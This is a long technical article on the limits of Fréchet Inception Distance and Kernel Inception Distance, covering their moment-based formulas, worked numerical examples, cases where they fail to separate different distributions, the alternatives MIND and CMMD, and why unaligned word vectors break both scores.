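# Limits of Fréchet Inception Distance and Kernel Inception Distance on unaligned data

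## How FID and KID score a generative model

Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) and Kernel Inception Distance (KID) are standard scores for image generators. *The Shape of Data* (Tsitsulin, Munkhoeva and colleagues, 2019) used them to compare word vectors from sixteen languages and found no meaningful structure in the results. The paper's own distance, computed from the shape of each dataset, put related languages, such as the Slavic ones, close together.

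FID and KID come from research on generated images, and how they score images helps explain their behaviour on word vectors. A word vector is a list of numbers that a program learns for a word from the texts in which the word occurs.

### Judging a generator by its collection of outputs

A generative model is a program that learns from many examples of some kind of data and then produces new ones. An image model usually generates each image from a new vector of random numbers, called noise. Researchers developed FID and KID alongside one family of these models, generative adversarial networks (GANs). In a GAN, one network, the generator, makes images while another, the discriminator, tries to tell them from real ones, and each improves by competing with the other. Many of today's image generators are diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it in steps.

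An image generated from noise has no single correct image to be compared with, so evaluators judge a generative model by how well its outputs as a whole match the real data. The outputs should contain the right kinds of picture, in the right proportions and with the right amount of variety. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel, Ramsauer et al., 2017), which introduced FID, states that any distance between the probability distributions of real data and model output can serve as a measure of performance. The distribution of real photographs has no known formula, so in practice evaluators estimate the distance from a reference set of real images and a candidate set of generated ones.

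Another way to grade a generator is likelihood, the probability that the model assigns to real data. Heusel and colleagues objected that likelihood depends heavily on assumptions about noise and that single samples can dominate it. The Inception Score, introduced in 2016, was the usual choice when FID appeared. It uses an image classifier to assign each generated image probabilities over a list of object categories, and the score is high when each image gets a confident label and the labels vary across the collection.

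The Inception Score is calculated without real images, which can produce odd results. *Demystifying MMD GANs* (Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues, 2018), which introduced KID, scored eight generators trained on bedroom photographs. Real bedroom photographs that the generators had not trained on got an Inception Score of 2.36, where higher is better. All eight generators scored higher, including one whose FID of about 293, against 2.5 for the real photographs, showed that it had clearly failed.

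### From images to features

FID and KID first run every image through a feature extractor, a fixed, pretrained network that turns an image or text into a vector of numbers called its features. Ideally, two images that look alike to a person get similar features. Comparing images pixel by pixel does not work well because moving a beagle ten pixels to the left changes almost every pixel value, although a viewer would call it the same picture.

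Both scores extract features with Inception-v3, a network trained to classify photographs into ImageNet categories. Heusel and colleagues use the activations of its last pooling layer, just before the classification step, which gives 2,048 numbers per image. Each collection of images becomes a set of points in a 2,048-dimensional space, and both scores depend only on these points.

The choice of extractor therefore matters a great deal, since a difference between images that leaves the features unchanged cannot affect the score. The other steps are the same for any extractor. For handwritten digits, which look nothing like ImageNet photographs, Bińkowski and colleagues replaced Inception with a small digit classifier and computed the scores in the same way. *MIND* (Berthet, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a general pipeline that generates outputs from noise, passes them through an extractor,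 and then applies any distance between the two sets of features, generated and real. FID and KID are two choices for that distance.

### Moments, and the calculation of FID

To compare two clouds of points, Heusel and colleagues started from the fact that two distributions are the same if and only if every function in a sufficiently rich family has the same average under both. The usual family is the polynomials, which are built from powers and products of the coordinates. The averages of these powers and products are called moments. The first moment is the mean. The second, taken about the mean, is the covariance, which measures how widely each coordinate varies and how far each pair of coordinates varies together. The third reflects skew, or asymmetry.

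There are infinitely many moments, and Heusel and colleagues used only the first two "for practical reasons". Higher moments are impractical because there are so many of them. With 2,048 features, there are 2,048 means and about 2.1 million distinct entries in the covariance matrix, but about 1.4 billion distinct third moments.

FID uses only the mean and covariance of the Inception features and models their distribution as a Gaussian, the many-dimensional form of the bell curve. Of all distributions with a given mean and covariance, the Gaussian has the greatest entropy, so it adds the least further information. The features are not actually Gaussian because, as Bińkowski and colleagues point out, they are never negative and about 2% of them are typically exactly zero.

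The calculation of FID then runs as follows.

1. Pass the real images through Inception-v3 and store 2,048 features for each. Do the same for a large number of generated images; Heusel and colleagues used 50,000.
2. Compute the mean vector and covariance matrix of each cloud. Call them μ₁ and Σ₁ for the generated images, μ₂ and Σ₂ for the real ones.
3. Treat each mean and covariance as the description of a Gaussian.
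4. Compute the Fréchet distance between the two Gaussians:

FID = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^(1/2))

The first term is the squared straight-line distance between the two means. The second compares the spreads of the two clouds. Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and the power of one half is a matrix square root. If the two clouds stretch along the same axes, the second term is the sum, over those axes, of the squared difference between the clouds' standard deviations.

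In a one-dimensional example, the first collection has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the second has mean 1 and standard deviation 2. The means contribute (0 − 1)² = 1. The variances are 1 and 4, so the spreads contribute 1 + 4 − 2√(1 × 4) = 1, which is also the squared difference of the standard deviations, (1 − 2)². The Fréchet distance is 1 + 1 = 2.

The formula has an older origin than image generation. Wu (2026), in *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances*, traces it to a 1957 paper by the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet. Fréchet considered every possible way of pairing draws from one probability distribution with draws from another, and one of the distances studied there was the smallest root-mean-square gap that any such pairing allows. For one-dimensional distributions with means a and a′ and standard deviations σ and σ′, the square of that distance is

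(a − a′)² + σ² + σ′² − 2ρσσ′

where ρ is the highest correlation that a pairing can reach. For two Gaussians ρ equals 1, and the expression collapses to the calculation just done. The pairing itself is easy to write down in the example. It matches each number x from the first collection with 1 + 2x in the second. The gap is 1 + x, and the average of (1 + x)² is 2. Later mathematicians know this as the 2-Wasserstein distance, and FID reports its square. The pairing is a device of the calculation, which finds the cheapest way to turn one cloud into the other. It needs no record of which item in one collection belongs with which in the other.

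FID has no unit and no upper limit, and lower is better. A value of zero means that the two means and the two covariances are equal. Heusel and colleagues illustrated the scale with generated faces at FIDs from 500 down to 3. They also tested the score by damaging photographs of celebrities in six ways: random noise, blur, black rectangles, a swirl, black and white specks, and mixing in unrelated ImageNet pictures. FID rose steadily with the amount of damage in all six, whereas the Inception Score sometimes stayed flat or moved the wrong way. This comparison was much of the case for FID, but it may be weaker evidence than it looked. When Bińkowski and colleagues ran similar tests, the Inception Score behaved more regularly than in the original paper, and they suspected that such results depend on small details of the evaluation.

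### KID and its three averages

Bińkowski and colleagues wanted a score that did not assume a Gaussian. They used the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two distributions that comes from average similarities within and between two samples. A function called a kernel supplies the similarity: it takes two vectors and returns one number. KID is the squared MMD between the two sets of Inception features, with the kernel

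k(x, y) = (x·y/d + 1)³

where x·y is the sum of the products of matching coordinates and d is the number of features, here 2,048. With this kernel in hand, one computes three averages:

- the average of k over all pairs of different generated images,
- the average of k over all pairs of different real images,
- the average of k over all pairs made of one generated and one real image.

KID is the average similarity between images within one set, plus the same average for the other set, minus twice the average similarity between images from different sets. If both sets come from the same distribution, images are on average as similar across sets as within them, so the terms cancel.

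The same one-dimensional example, now with both collections Gaussian, shows what the cubic kernel brings in. Within the first collection the average of k is 4, within the second it is 248, and between them it is 16. So the squared MMD is 4 + 248 − 32 = 220. Multiplying out the cube gives another route to the same total. With d = 1 the kernel equals x³y³ + 3x²y² + 3xy + 1, and the three averages combine into

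3(difference in the average of x)² + 3(difference in the average of x²)² + (difference in the average of x³)²

The first collection has averages 0, 1 and 0 for x, x² and x³, and the second has 1, 5 and 13. Squaring the differences and weighting them by 3, 3 and 1 gives 3 + 48 + 169 = 220. The real calculation uses products of up to three different coordinates instead of simple powers. KID therefore compares the two collections only on moments up to the third, one order further than FID. *The DynaCell Evaluation Suite for Dynamic 3D Virtual Staining of Live Cells* (2026), which applies KID to predicted microscope images, warns of this limit next to its definition of the score.

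The example also shows that FID and KID have different scales, with an FID of 2 and a KID of 220. In published work, FID is usually the larger number. The best bedroom generator in the 2018 paper had an FID of about 32 and a KID of 0.028.

KID uses a cubic kernel partly for practical reasons. The kernel has no settings to tune. It also differs from the kernels in the MMD objectives that the researchers were training generators to minimise, and a score too close to the training objective might have favoured their own models.

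Excluding each image's similarity to itself from the within-set averages makes the KID estimate unbiased, meaning that its average over many repeated samples of any size equals the true value. An individual KID can therefore come out slightly below zero when the two collections are very close. FID has no unbiased estimator, and its value shifts with the number of images. The number of comparisons KID requires grows with the square of the sample size, so users average over small subsets. Bińkowski and colleagues used 100 draws of 1,000 images each.

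### Where the two scores stand in 2026

New image generators still have to report FID. *The Fault in Our Metrics* (Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a replacement, calls FID "arguably the most widely used evaluation metric" and lists KID among the other popular ones. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) describes the field as having spent nearly a decade lowering FID. The protocol has hardly changed since 2017. *RenGen* (2026), a recent generator, computes FID by comparing the statistics of 50,000 samples, fifty for each ImageNet category, with those of the ImageNet training images.

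The Fréchet distance is also used with other feature extractors. Yang and colleagues define it for any extractor and sensibly reserve the name FID for Inception-v3. The calculation from means and covariances is the same for every extractor.

### Unpaired data and unaligned data

Two collections can fail to line up in two quite separate ways, and the word "unaligned" gets used for both.

Two collections in the same feature space are unpaired if there is no record of which item in one corresponds to which in the other. Generated and real faces are unpaired, for example, because no generated face is meant to depict a particular real person. FID and KID suit generators because they don't need this record. Reordering the real images doesn't change the mean and covariance used in FID or the three averages used in KID. But the scores also ignore true correspondences where they exist. *Rethinking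 Communication Metrics* (2026) considers systems that send a compressed description of a picture and let the receiver generate an image from it. FID can show that the received images look realistic as a set, but not that any one of them preserves the content of the picture that was sent.

Two collections of vectors are unaligned when their coordinates have no shared meaning. For example, suppose one program learns vectors for Polish words and another, starting from different random numbers, learns vectors for Turkish words. Even if the vectors have the same length, the seventeenth number in a Polish vector has nothing to do with the seventeenth number in a Turkish one. FID and KID both need coordinates to correspond, because FID subtracts one mean from the other coordinate by coordinate and KID multiplies matching coordinates in x·y. If unaligned vectors have the same length, the formulas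 still give a number, but it mixes real differences with arbitrary effects of training. If the lengths differ, the subtraction and the product are undefined.

Pairing and a shared coordinate system are independent conditions. A bilingual dictionary would pair the Polish words with the Turkish ones, but their coordinates would remain unrelated unless one took the extra step of using the dictionary to work out a common system. Real and generated photographs that have passed through the same Inception network are represented in the same coordinate system but are not paired.

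Tsitsulin and colleagues use "unaligned" in both senses. They apply it to languages with no list matching the words of one to the words of another, and to spaces such as the final layers of two image networks with 512 and 64 features. Their word vectors lacked both a dictionary and common coordinates. Going by the formulas, only the lack of common coordinates could have hurt FID and KID.

### Extrinsic and intrinsic properties

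The shape-based distance avoids the problem by using a different kind of information, and a drawing shows the difference. The lower left corner of a sheet of graph paper has an oval ring of dots, wider than it is tall, with a tight clump of dots in the middle. A transparent film over the sheet has a tracing of every dot.

Extrinsic properties of a dataset depend on where its points lie in a given coordinate system. For the traced dots, that system is the grid underneath, and examples are the dots' average position and how far they spread from left to right. Intrinsic properties depend only on relations among the points of one dataset, such as each dot's distance to its nearest neighbour, the two separate groups, and the empty band between the clump and the ring.

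Sliding the film to the upper right corner and giving it a quarter turn changes the average position and the left-to-right spread, since the oval now stands on end. The distances, the two groups and the empty band stay the same. Shifts and rotations are isometries, transformations that preserve all distances. Isometries never change intrinsic properties, but they can change means and covariances, which is why Tsitsulin and colleagues class FID and KID as extrinsic measures. If the film slides five squares to the right without turning, the Fréchet distance between the drawing and its tracing is 25, the square of the shift.

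For image generators, this sensitivity to position is mostly useful. The same network processes the real and generated images, so if their clouds sit in different places, the images have different features, and the score should reflect that. But when two sets of word vectors come from separate training runs, their positions are arbitrary, so a score that depends on position can be large even if the two clouds have the same shape.

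## Differences that low-order moments cannot show

FID and KID can be zero for two very different collections of images, even when the collections share a feature space. The scores use only a few moments of the features, and very different sets of feature vectors can have the same values for those moments.

### When the Fréchet distance is zero

Suppose two clouds both have mean μ and covariance Σ. The squared distance between their means is zero, and the part of the formula that compares spreads becomes Tr(Σ + Σ − 2(ΣΣ)^(1/2)). Since (ΣΣ)^(1/2) = Σ, this term is also zero. The formula uses only the means and covariances, so the Fréchet distance is zero however else the clouds differ.

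*What FID Hides* (Chen, 2026) proves that any distribution with nonzero variance shares its mean and covariance with at least one other distribution. If the distribution is not Gaussian, the Gaussian with the same mean and covariance is one example. If it is Gaussian, one can construct another by starting at the mean and moving one standard deviation forward or back along each principal axis, with each direction chosen by an independent fair coin toss. The resulting distribution has the same mean and covariance but consists of finitely many points.

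FID can be zero for two different distributions because it fits a Gaussian to each. In one dimension, Fréchet's original distance depends partly on ρ, the highest correlation that any pairing of the two distributions can reach. FID in effect assumes that ρ is 1, its value for two Gaussians. For other shapes ρ can be lower, and the true distance is then above zero even when the means and standard deviations agree.

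### KID as a sum of squared moment differences

The expansion of the cubic kernel for a single feature carries over to d features:

(x·y/d + 1)³ = (x·y)³/d³ + 3(x·y)²/d² + 3(x·y)/d + 1

The squared term shows how the rest works. Written out, (x·y)² is the sum, over all pairs of coordinates i and j, of (xᵢxⱼ)(yᵢyⱼ). Because x and y are independent draws, the average of this product is the average of xᵢxⱼ times the average of yᵢyⱼ. Call the average a for the generated images and b for the real ones. The within-set averages contribute a² and b², the cross-set average contributes −2ab, and the total is (a − b)². The same steps work for single coordinates and for products of three, and the constant 1 cancels. So

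KID = 3A₁ + 3A₂ + A₃

where A₁ is the squared difference in the average of a coordinate, averaged over all d coordinates. A₂ is the same quantity for products of two coordinates, averaged over all d² ordered pairs, and A₃ is the same for products of three, averaged over all d³ ordered triples.

KID is a weighted sum of squared differences between moments, so it is zero exactly when all the moments up to the third agree. In principle it is stricter than the Fréchet distance, because a KID of zero implies a Fréchet distance of zero, but not the other way round.

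### Three cases against a standard Gaussian

Three simple distributions, each with mean 0 and variance 1 like the standard Gaussian, illustrate this numerically. The last column gives the square of Fréchet's original distance, computed from the actual distributions instead of fitted Gaussians.

| Distribution | Third moment | Fourth moment | FD to Gaussian | KID to Gaussian | True squared distance |
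|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Gaussian | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fair coin: −1 or +1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 2 with probability 1/5, −1/2 with probability 4/5 | 1.5 | 3.25 | 0 | 2.25 | 0.60 |
| Uniform between −√3 and √3 | 0 | 1.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |

The coin has two clusters with nothing between them, while the Gaussian has one cluster that peaks in the middle. FID and KID are both zero for this pair, and the first moment that differs is the fourth. Both scores are also zero when the uniform distribution is compared with the Gaussian, although the uniform distribution never produces a value beyond 1.73 in either direction and about one Gaussian draw in twelve falls outside that range.

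FID and KID differ on a distribution that takes the value 2 with probability 1/5 and −1/2 with probability 4/5. Its mean is 2/5 − 2/5 = 0 and its variance is 4/5 + 1/5 = 1, which match the standard Gaussian, so the Fréchet distance between the two is zero. Its third moment is 8/5 − 1/10 = 1.5, while the Gaussian's is 0, and KID is the square of that difference, 2.25.

KID's advantage shrinks quickly with more features, because A₃ is an average over d³ triples. If all 2,048 Inception features were independent and each had this skew, only the 2,048 triples that repeat a single coordinate would differ, and KID would be 2,048 × 2.25 / 2,048³, or about 5 × 10⁻⁷. Chen measured a KID of about 10⁻⁴, nearly two hundred times larger, between two sets of 2,500 real photographs, where the difference is only sampling noise. Skew shared by many features would count for more, but KID also did poorly in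 a controlled test. Chen added mild and severe skew to real image features, restored the mean and covariance, and checked how often each score rated the severe version as worse. KID did so in 61 of 100 comparisons and FID in 50, the rate expected from guessing.

*Evaluating generative networks using Gaussian mixtures of image features* (Luzi, Ortiz Marrero and colleagues, 2021) plots five visibly different curves with an FID of zero between every pair. Tsitsulin and colleagues open their paper with two distributions that share their first three moments, for which KID is also near zero.

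### Matching the moments of real images

These examples are artificial, and one might doubt that actual images could have such features. Berthet and colleagues tested this with a many-dimensional version of the coin. Their recipe produces a set of weighted points with exactly the mean and covariance of any chosen distribution:

1. Find the r perpendicular directions along which the distribution varies, and the variance λ along each.
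2. Add up the variances to get the total, T.
3. In each direction, place one point at distance √T from the mean on either side.
4. Give each of the two points the probability λ/2T.

The two points in each direction balance around the mean, so the mean is correct. Each point's squared distance from the mean is T, and the pair has total probability λ/T, so the variance in that direction is λ, as required. In one dimension, the construction reduces to the coin example. For Inception features, r can be as high as 2,048, so the construction uses up to 4,096 points.

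The researchers then took 4,096 copies of a single image and assigned one of the points to each. An optimiser adjusted the pixels of each copy to move its Inception features towards its assigned point. The changes were too small to notice, so the paper shows them magnified a hundredfold. The set still looked like 4,096 copies of one image, but its FID had fallen to 11.2% of the starting value.

The features did not reach their targets exactly, or FID would have been zero. One likely reason is that Inception features are never negative, while many of the target points probably have negative coordinates. The result is also only a ratio, without absolute FID values. The starting FID is very high because identical copies have no spread, so 11.2% of it may still be a poor score compared with those of good generators.

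Chen began with 512 images of random noise and adjusted their pixels until their Inception mean and covariance approached those of a reference set of ImageNet photographs. The images still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, better than the 58.6 of real photographs not used in the optimisation. KID did not separate the two sets, with values of about −0.00005 for the noise and 0.00001 for the photographs. The FID gap is partly due to the small sample. With 512 images, random error inflates FID for the real photographs, whereas the optimiser could fit the noise images to the random peculiarities of the reference set.

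### How MIND works

Berthet and colleagues designed the Monge Inception Distance (MIND) partly to resist this kind of manipulation. It does not use moments and instead compares the features in one dimension at a time.

1. Choose a random direction in the feature space and project every feature vector onto it, which leaves one number per image.
2. Sort the numbers from the generated images and, separately, those from the real ones.
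3. Pair the smallest with the smallest, the next with the next, and so on, and average the squared gaps.
4. Repeat for many directions (the authors used 1,000), average the results, and multiply by 3d to bring them into FID's usual range.

In one dimension, pairing two lists in sorted order minimizes the mean squared difference between paired values, so the third step gives the exact squared 2-Wasserstein distance between them. For the coin, the Gaussian draws below zero pair with −1 and those above zero pair with +1, which gives the 0.40 in the table. The average over directions is the sliced Wasserstein distance, which in theory is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

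MIND also needs less computation than FID because it doesn't use a covariance matrix. In the paper's tests, MIND needed only 5,000 images to distinguish generated pictures from real ones, while FID needed more than 10,000.

In the test with 4,096 copies, MIND fell to 31.1% of its starting value. That is a much smaller drop than FID's, but the pictures still looked identical, and the metric had lost more than two thirds of its value. Fréchet's formula shows what was left. Along one direction, the squared distance between projections with means a and a′ and standard deviations σ and σ′ is

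(a − a′)² + (σ − σ′)² + 2σσ′(1 − ρ)

The last term reflects differences in shape and is zero only when ρ is 1 or either σ is 0. At the start all the generated images were identical, so their σ was 0 and MIND compared only means and spreads. The paper also tested a "sliced FID", which uses only the terms for means and spreads, and it fell to 4.2%. If both metrics used the same images and directions, about 27 of MIND's remaining 31 percentage points came from differences in shape.

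Using random projections limits how much of a distribution's shape a method like MIND can detect. Each projection is a weighted sum of thousands of coordinates, and such sums tend towards a Gaussian even when the original distribution is not Gaussian. *Fast Approximation of the Generalized Sliced-Wasserstein Distance* (2022) reviews the result that one-dimensional projections of a high-dimensional vector are approximately Gaussian under mild assumptions. *Fast Approximation of the Sliced-Wasserstein Distance Using Concentration of Random Projections* (2021) uses this result to approximate the sliced distance quickly, with guarantees for high-dimensional data whose coordinates depend only weakly on one another. As the projections become more Gaussian, MIND comes closer to comparing only their means and variances.

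An independent test by Chen found MIND better than FID and KID but far from reliable. Chen altered real image features in eight ways, such as shifting them, skewing them or splitting them into clusters, with increasing severity. The average correlation between severity and score was 0.27 for FID, 0.38 for KID and 0.53 for MIND. Chen's proposed method, which combines kernel and nearest-neighbour tests, reached 0.83. Each sample had 200 images, far fewer than the 5,000 that MIND's designers recommend, so MIND would probably do better with larger samples.

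### Why the Gaussian kernel did little better

In the test with copies, Berthet and colleagues included an MMD with a Gaussian kernel, exp(−|x − y|²/2σ²) up to the scaling of σ, where the bandwidth σ controls how fast similarity fades with distance. This MMD fell to 12.2% of its starting value, almost exactly as far as FID. This is the more surprising result because the Gaussian kernel, unlike the cubic kernel in KID, is characteristic, which means that the MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

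In two dimensions the guarantee works in practice. *Rethinking FID* (Jayasumana et al., 2024) compared a round Gaussian with a mixture of four smaller ones, which were moved apart and shrunk so that the overall mean and covariance stayed fixed. The Fréchet distance stayed at zero while the Gaussian-kernel MMD rose from 0 to about 245. KID would also have stayed at zero, because the mixture is symmetric about its centre and so its third moments are zero, like the Gaussian's.

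But the guarantee is only that the distance between different distributions is above zero, and that distance can still be arbitrarily small. For the coin and the standard Gaussian, the squared MMD is about 0.04 with a bandwidth of 1 and about 0.000000007 with a bandwidth of 10. The second value is too small to distinguish from sampling error with any realistic sample size.

In high dimension, the usual choice of bandwidth leads to the same problem. The squared distance between two points is a sum over thousands of coordinates, so almost all pairs of points are about equally far apart, and the usual bandwidth matches this typical distance. Over the narrow range of distances that occur, the Gaussian kernel is almost a linear function of squared distance. If it were exactly linear, the MMD would respond only to differences between the means. Because the kernel is slightly curved, the MMD also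 responds to differences in covariance and, much more weakly, in higher moments.

*Kernel Two-Sample Tests in High Dimension* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) shows how the number of samples determines which differences between distributions the MMD can detect. Let N be the total number of samples and p the number of dimensions, both growing. If N grows more slowly than √p, the MMD detects differences in the means and in the total variance. If N grows more slowly than p^(3/2), it mainly detects differences in means and covariances, the same information that FID uses. It can detect differences in fourth moments only if N grows faster. For 2,048 features, p^(3/2) is about 93,000, while the test by Berthet and colleagues had 4,096 altered images and at most about 50,000 real ones. This comparison is only suggestive, because the theorem concerns rates of growth and sets no threshold for any particular dimension,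 and because Berthet and colleagues do not report their bandwidth. But the theory suggests that the MMD should fall about as far as FID once the means and covariances match, and it did.

A narrower bandwidth can recover some of the lost information. In one test, Chen replaced part of a real sample with slightly altered duplicates of other members, then restored the mean and covariance. FID, KID and a kernel test with the usual bandwidth showed almost no relation to the share of duplicates, while the same kernel test with about a sixth of that bandwidth had correlations with it between 0.84 and 0.98. However, the narrow kernel was weak at detecting simple shifts and changes of spread. In *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions*, Jia, Luo and colleagues (2026) write that the power of high-dimensional MMD in general depends critically on the bandwidth, and that a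 badly chosen one needs many more samples. A user who does not know in advance what kind of difference to look for has no obvious way to choose the bandwidth.

### Are real features close enough to Gaussian?

Defenders of FID can reply that coins and optimised noise are irrelevant. If the features of ordinary images were Gaussian, their mean and covariance would determine the whole distribution, and a Fréchet distance of zero would mean that the two feature distributions were identical.

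Several groups have tested whether Inception features are normally distributed. Luzi and colleagues tested each of the 2,048 features separately on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, and all of them failed. Jayasumana and colleagues ran three tests on 30,000 photographs from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, and all three rejected normality. They argued that this is expected, because features that feed a simple classifier separating a thousand categories should form something like a thousand clusters instead of a single cloud. *Assessing the Distributional Fidelity of Synthetic Chest X-rays* (2025) reports strong departures from normality for handwritten digits and small photographs, both real and synthetic.

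A failed test gives little information about the size of a departure, though. *Two-Way Is Better Than One* (2026), a paper on image classifiers that learn new categories over time, warns that one of these tests, Mardia's, can reject normality in large, high-dimensional samples even when the deviations are mild and have no practical effect. According to the *Supplementary Material for Rethinking FID* (2024), Mardia's kurtosis statistic for the COCO photographs lay 19,023 standard deviations from its expected value. That figure depends heavily on the sample size. Converting it back shows that the average fourth power of an image's distance from the centre, measured relative to the cloud's own spread, was about 15% higher than for a Gaussian.

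Fifteen per cent is large in 2,048 dimensions, where nearly all the points in a Gaussian cloud lie at almost the same distance from the centre. For the COCO features, this figure implies that squared distances varied about twelve times as widely as they would for a Gaussian. Some photographs lie much further from the centre than others, and a mean and a covariance cannot capture this.

The better defence of FID is that it can be accurate even when features are not Gaussian. In Fréchet's formula, ρ equals 1 whenever one distribution is a shifted and stretched copy of the other, whatever shape they share. The Fréchet distance would therefore still be accurate if generated features were skewed and clustered in the same way as real ones. This defence depends on whether a generator that matches the mean and covariance of real features also tends to match the rest of their distribution.

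Ordinary changes to a generator often shift the mean and covariance along with the rest of the distribution. Chen took a face generator, lowered a setting that trades variety for quality, and compared each batch with the generator's normal output. As variety fell, FID rose from 6 to 7, then 22, then 58. KID, a Gaussian-kernel MMD and Chen's own score all ranked the batches in the same order. Reduced variety shrinks the covariance, so FID was almost certain to detect it.

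But FID does not check whether the shapes agree. In another test, Chen fitted a Gaussian to the features of real photographs and drew random vectors from it, which were not the features of any image. Measured against the same photographs, these vectors had an FID of 1.2, while a second set of real photographs scored 2.5. The random vectors did better because they came from the reference set's own mean and covariance, whereas the second set of photographs had its own sampling error. The gap was about as wide on a second image collection and with a different extractor. The defence is therefore reasonable for generators that were not optimised for the score, and weak for those that were, including recent ones trained directly on the Fréchet distance.

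### CMMD, and what it actually measures

Jayasumana and colleagues proposed CMMD, which replaces both parts of FID. It takes features from CLIP, a network trained on 400 million images with their captions, and compares them using an MMD with a Gaussian kernel. CLIP features also failed the normality tests, so the researchers dropped the Gaussian fit instead of applying it to the new features.

Their main evidence came from human raters, who compared images from Muse, a text-to-image model, with images from a version of Muse that stopped its refinement early. Both versions used the same 1,633 prompts. Raters preferred the full model in 92.5% of the comparisons and the early-stopped one in 6.9%. FID, where lower is better, was 18.4 for the early-stopped model and 21.4 for the full one, and KID was also better for the early-stopped model. CMMD was better for the full model, at 0.72 against 0.95,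 in line with the raters' preference.

The Gaussian assumption alone does not explain this result, because KID does not make that assumption and was also wrong. FID and KID both use the Inception network and compare only low-order moments. CMMD replaces both the network and the distance, so the experiment alone cannot show which change mattered.

The kernel provides a strong hint. Jayasumana and colleagues explain that the Gaussian kernel is an infinite series of polynomial kernels, so it covers moments of every order. They also scale every CLIP vector to length 1 and set the bandwidth to 10. With those settings the kernel is a constant times

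1 + 0.01(x·y) + 0.00005(x·y)² + …

and the weights keep shrinking from there. The term for second moments has one two-hundredth of the weight of the term for means, and the term for fourth moments has about one twenty-four-millionth. Unless the means nearly coincide, CMMD is close to a multiple of the squared distance between the two average CLIP vectors. That is less information about the shape of the distribution than FID uses. CMMD's agreement with the human raters therefore probably owes much more to CLIP's features than to the higher moments that its kernel covers in theory.

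## Why the scores need a shared coordinate system

FID and KID compare low-order moments, so they can miss real differences between two collections in the same feature space. When the collections do not share a feature space, the scores can also be large even if the two point clouds have identical shapes.

### A cloud and its quarter turn

A two-dimensional Gaussian cloud centred on zero, with variance 9 along the horizontal axis and 1 along the vertical, has covariance diag(9, 1), the matrix with 9 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Rotating the cloud 90 degrees about its centre changes the covariance to diag(1, 9). The rotation is an isometry, so the distance between any two points stays the same.

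The two means are equal, so only the spreads contribute to the Fréchet distance. Each covariance has trace 10. The product of the two matrices is diag(9, 9), its square root is diag(3, 3), and the trace of that is 6. So

FD = 10 + 10 − 2 × 6 = 8

For KID, the formula 3A₁ + 3A₂ + A₃ reduces to 3A₂, because the first and third moments of a Gaussian centred on zero are zero. The horizontal and vertical second moments each differ by 8, and the two mixed ones are equal. So A₂ is (64 + 64)/4 = 32, and KID is 3 × 32 = 96.

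A third collection has a quarter of its points at each of the corners (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1). Its mean is zero, its covariance is diag(9, 1), and its third moments are all zero. Its Fréchet distance and KID from the original cloud are both 0. By both scores, these four isolated clumps are therefore closer to the original cloud than its rotated copy is.

Smaller rotations change the scores less. For a rotation by an angle θ, the Fréchet distance is 20 − 2√(36 + 64cos²θ) and KID is 96sin²θ. At 30 degrees, the Fréchet distance is about 1.7 and KID is about 24; at 45 degrees, they are about 3.5 and 48. Rotating a perfectly round cloud centred on zero changes neither score. Rotating both clouds together also has no effect, since the scores depend only on their relative orientation.

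KID also depends on the position of the origin. Two one-dimensional Gaussians with mean 0 and variances 1 and 4 have a KID of 27. Shifting both by 1 raises the KID to 108, while the Fréchet distance stays at 1.

Each collection can be written as a table with a row for every item and a column for every feature. Shuffling the rows doesn't change either score, but the columns must be in the same order in both tables. Swapping the two columns in one copy of the cloud's table changes its covariance from diag(9, 1) to diag(1, 9), and the scores are again 8 and 96.

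Neither score is defined when one table has more columns than the other. Shnitzer, Yurochkin and colleagues (2022) note this limit for MMD in general in *Log-Euclidean Signatures for Intrinsic Distances Between Unaligned Datasets*. Filling the shorter vectors with zeros gives an arbitrary number, because the result depends on which column gets the zeros. Suppose we compare a one-dimensional collection with variance 4 to the diag(9, 1) cloud. The Fréchet distance is (3 − 2)² + (1 − 0)² = 2 if the zeros go in the second column, and (3 − 0)² + (1 − 2)² = 10 if they go in the first.

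### Why separately trained word vectors have arbitrary coordinates

The skip-gram method gives each word a target vector, used when the word is at the centre of a passage, and a context vector, used when it appears near another word. Training raises the dot product of a target and a context vector if the two words occur together in the text, and lowers it for randomly drawn pairs. Yrjänäinen, Boström and colleagues (2025) point out in *Posterior Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings* that the training objective depends on the vectors only through these dot products.

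For example, the target vector (1, 2) and the context vector (3, 1) have dot product 5. A quarter turn takes them to (−2, 1) and (−1, 3), whose dot product is also 5. Rotating every vector in the vocabulary the same way leaves the objective unchanged. The text therefore does not determine the orientation, which depends on the random numbers from which training started.

Stretching, like rotation, can preserve all the dot products. If we triple the first coordinate of every target vector and divide the first coordinate of every context vector by three, (3, 2) and (1, 1) again give 5, but the distances between target vectors change. Yrjänäinen and colleagues show that adjusting the context vectors can compensate for any invertible matrix applied to the target vectors. With 300 features, such a matrix has 90,000 free entries. A penalty on the length of the vectors removes the stretching but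 still allows every rotation. Carrington, Bharath and Preston (2019), in *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings*, argue that some published differences in quality between sets of word vectors may result from which equivalent solution training happened to reach.

In practice, rotation seems to account for much of the difference between runs. In *When Embedding Models Meet*, Maystre, Ortega Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) trained vectors for films on viewers' ratings, then retrained them on data from later months. They searched for similar films by comparing a film's vector from one version with the vectors from another. The search failed on the raw vectors, even though both versions described largely the same films. Rotating one version onto the other worked better than every other alignment method they tested, including a general linear map, which can also stretch the vectors.

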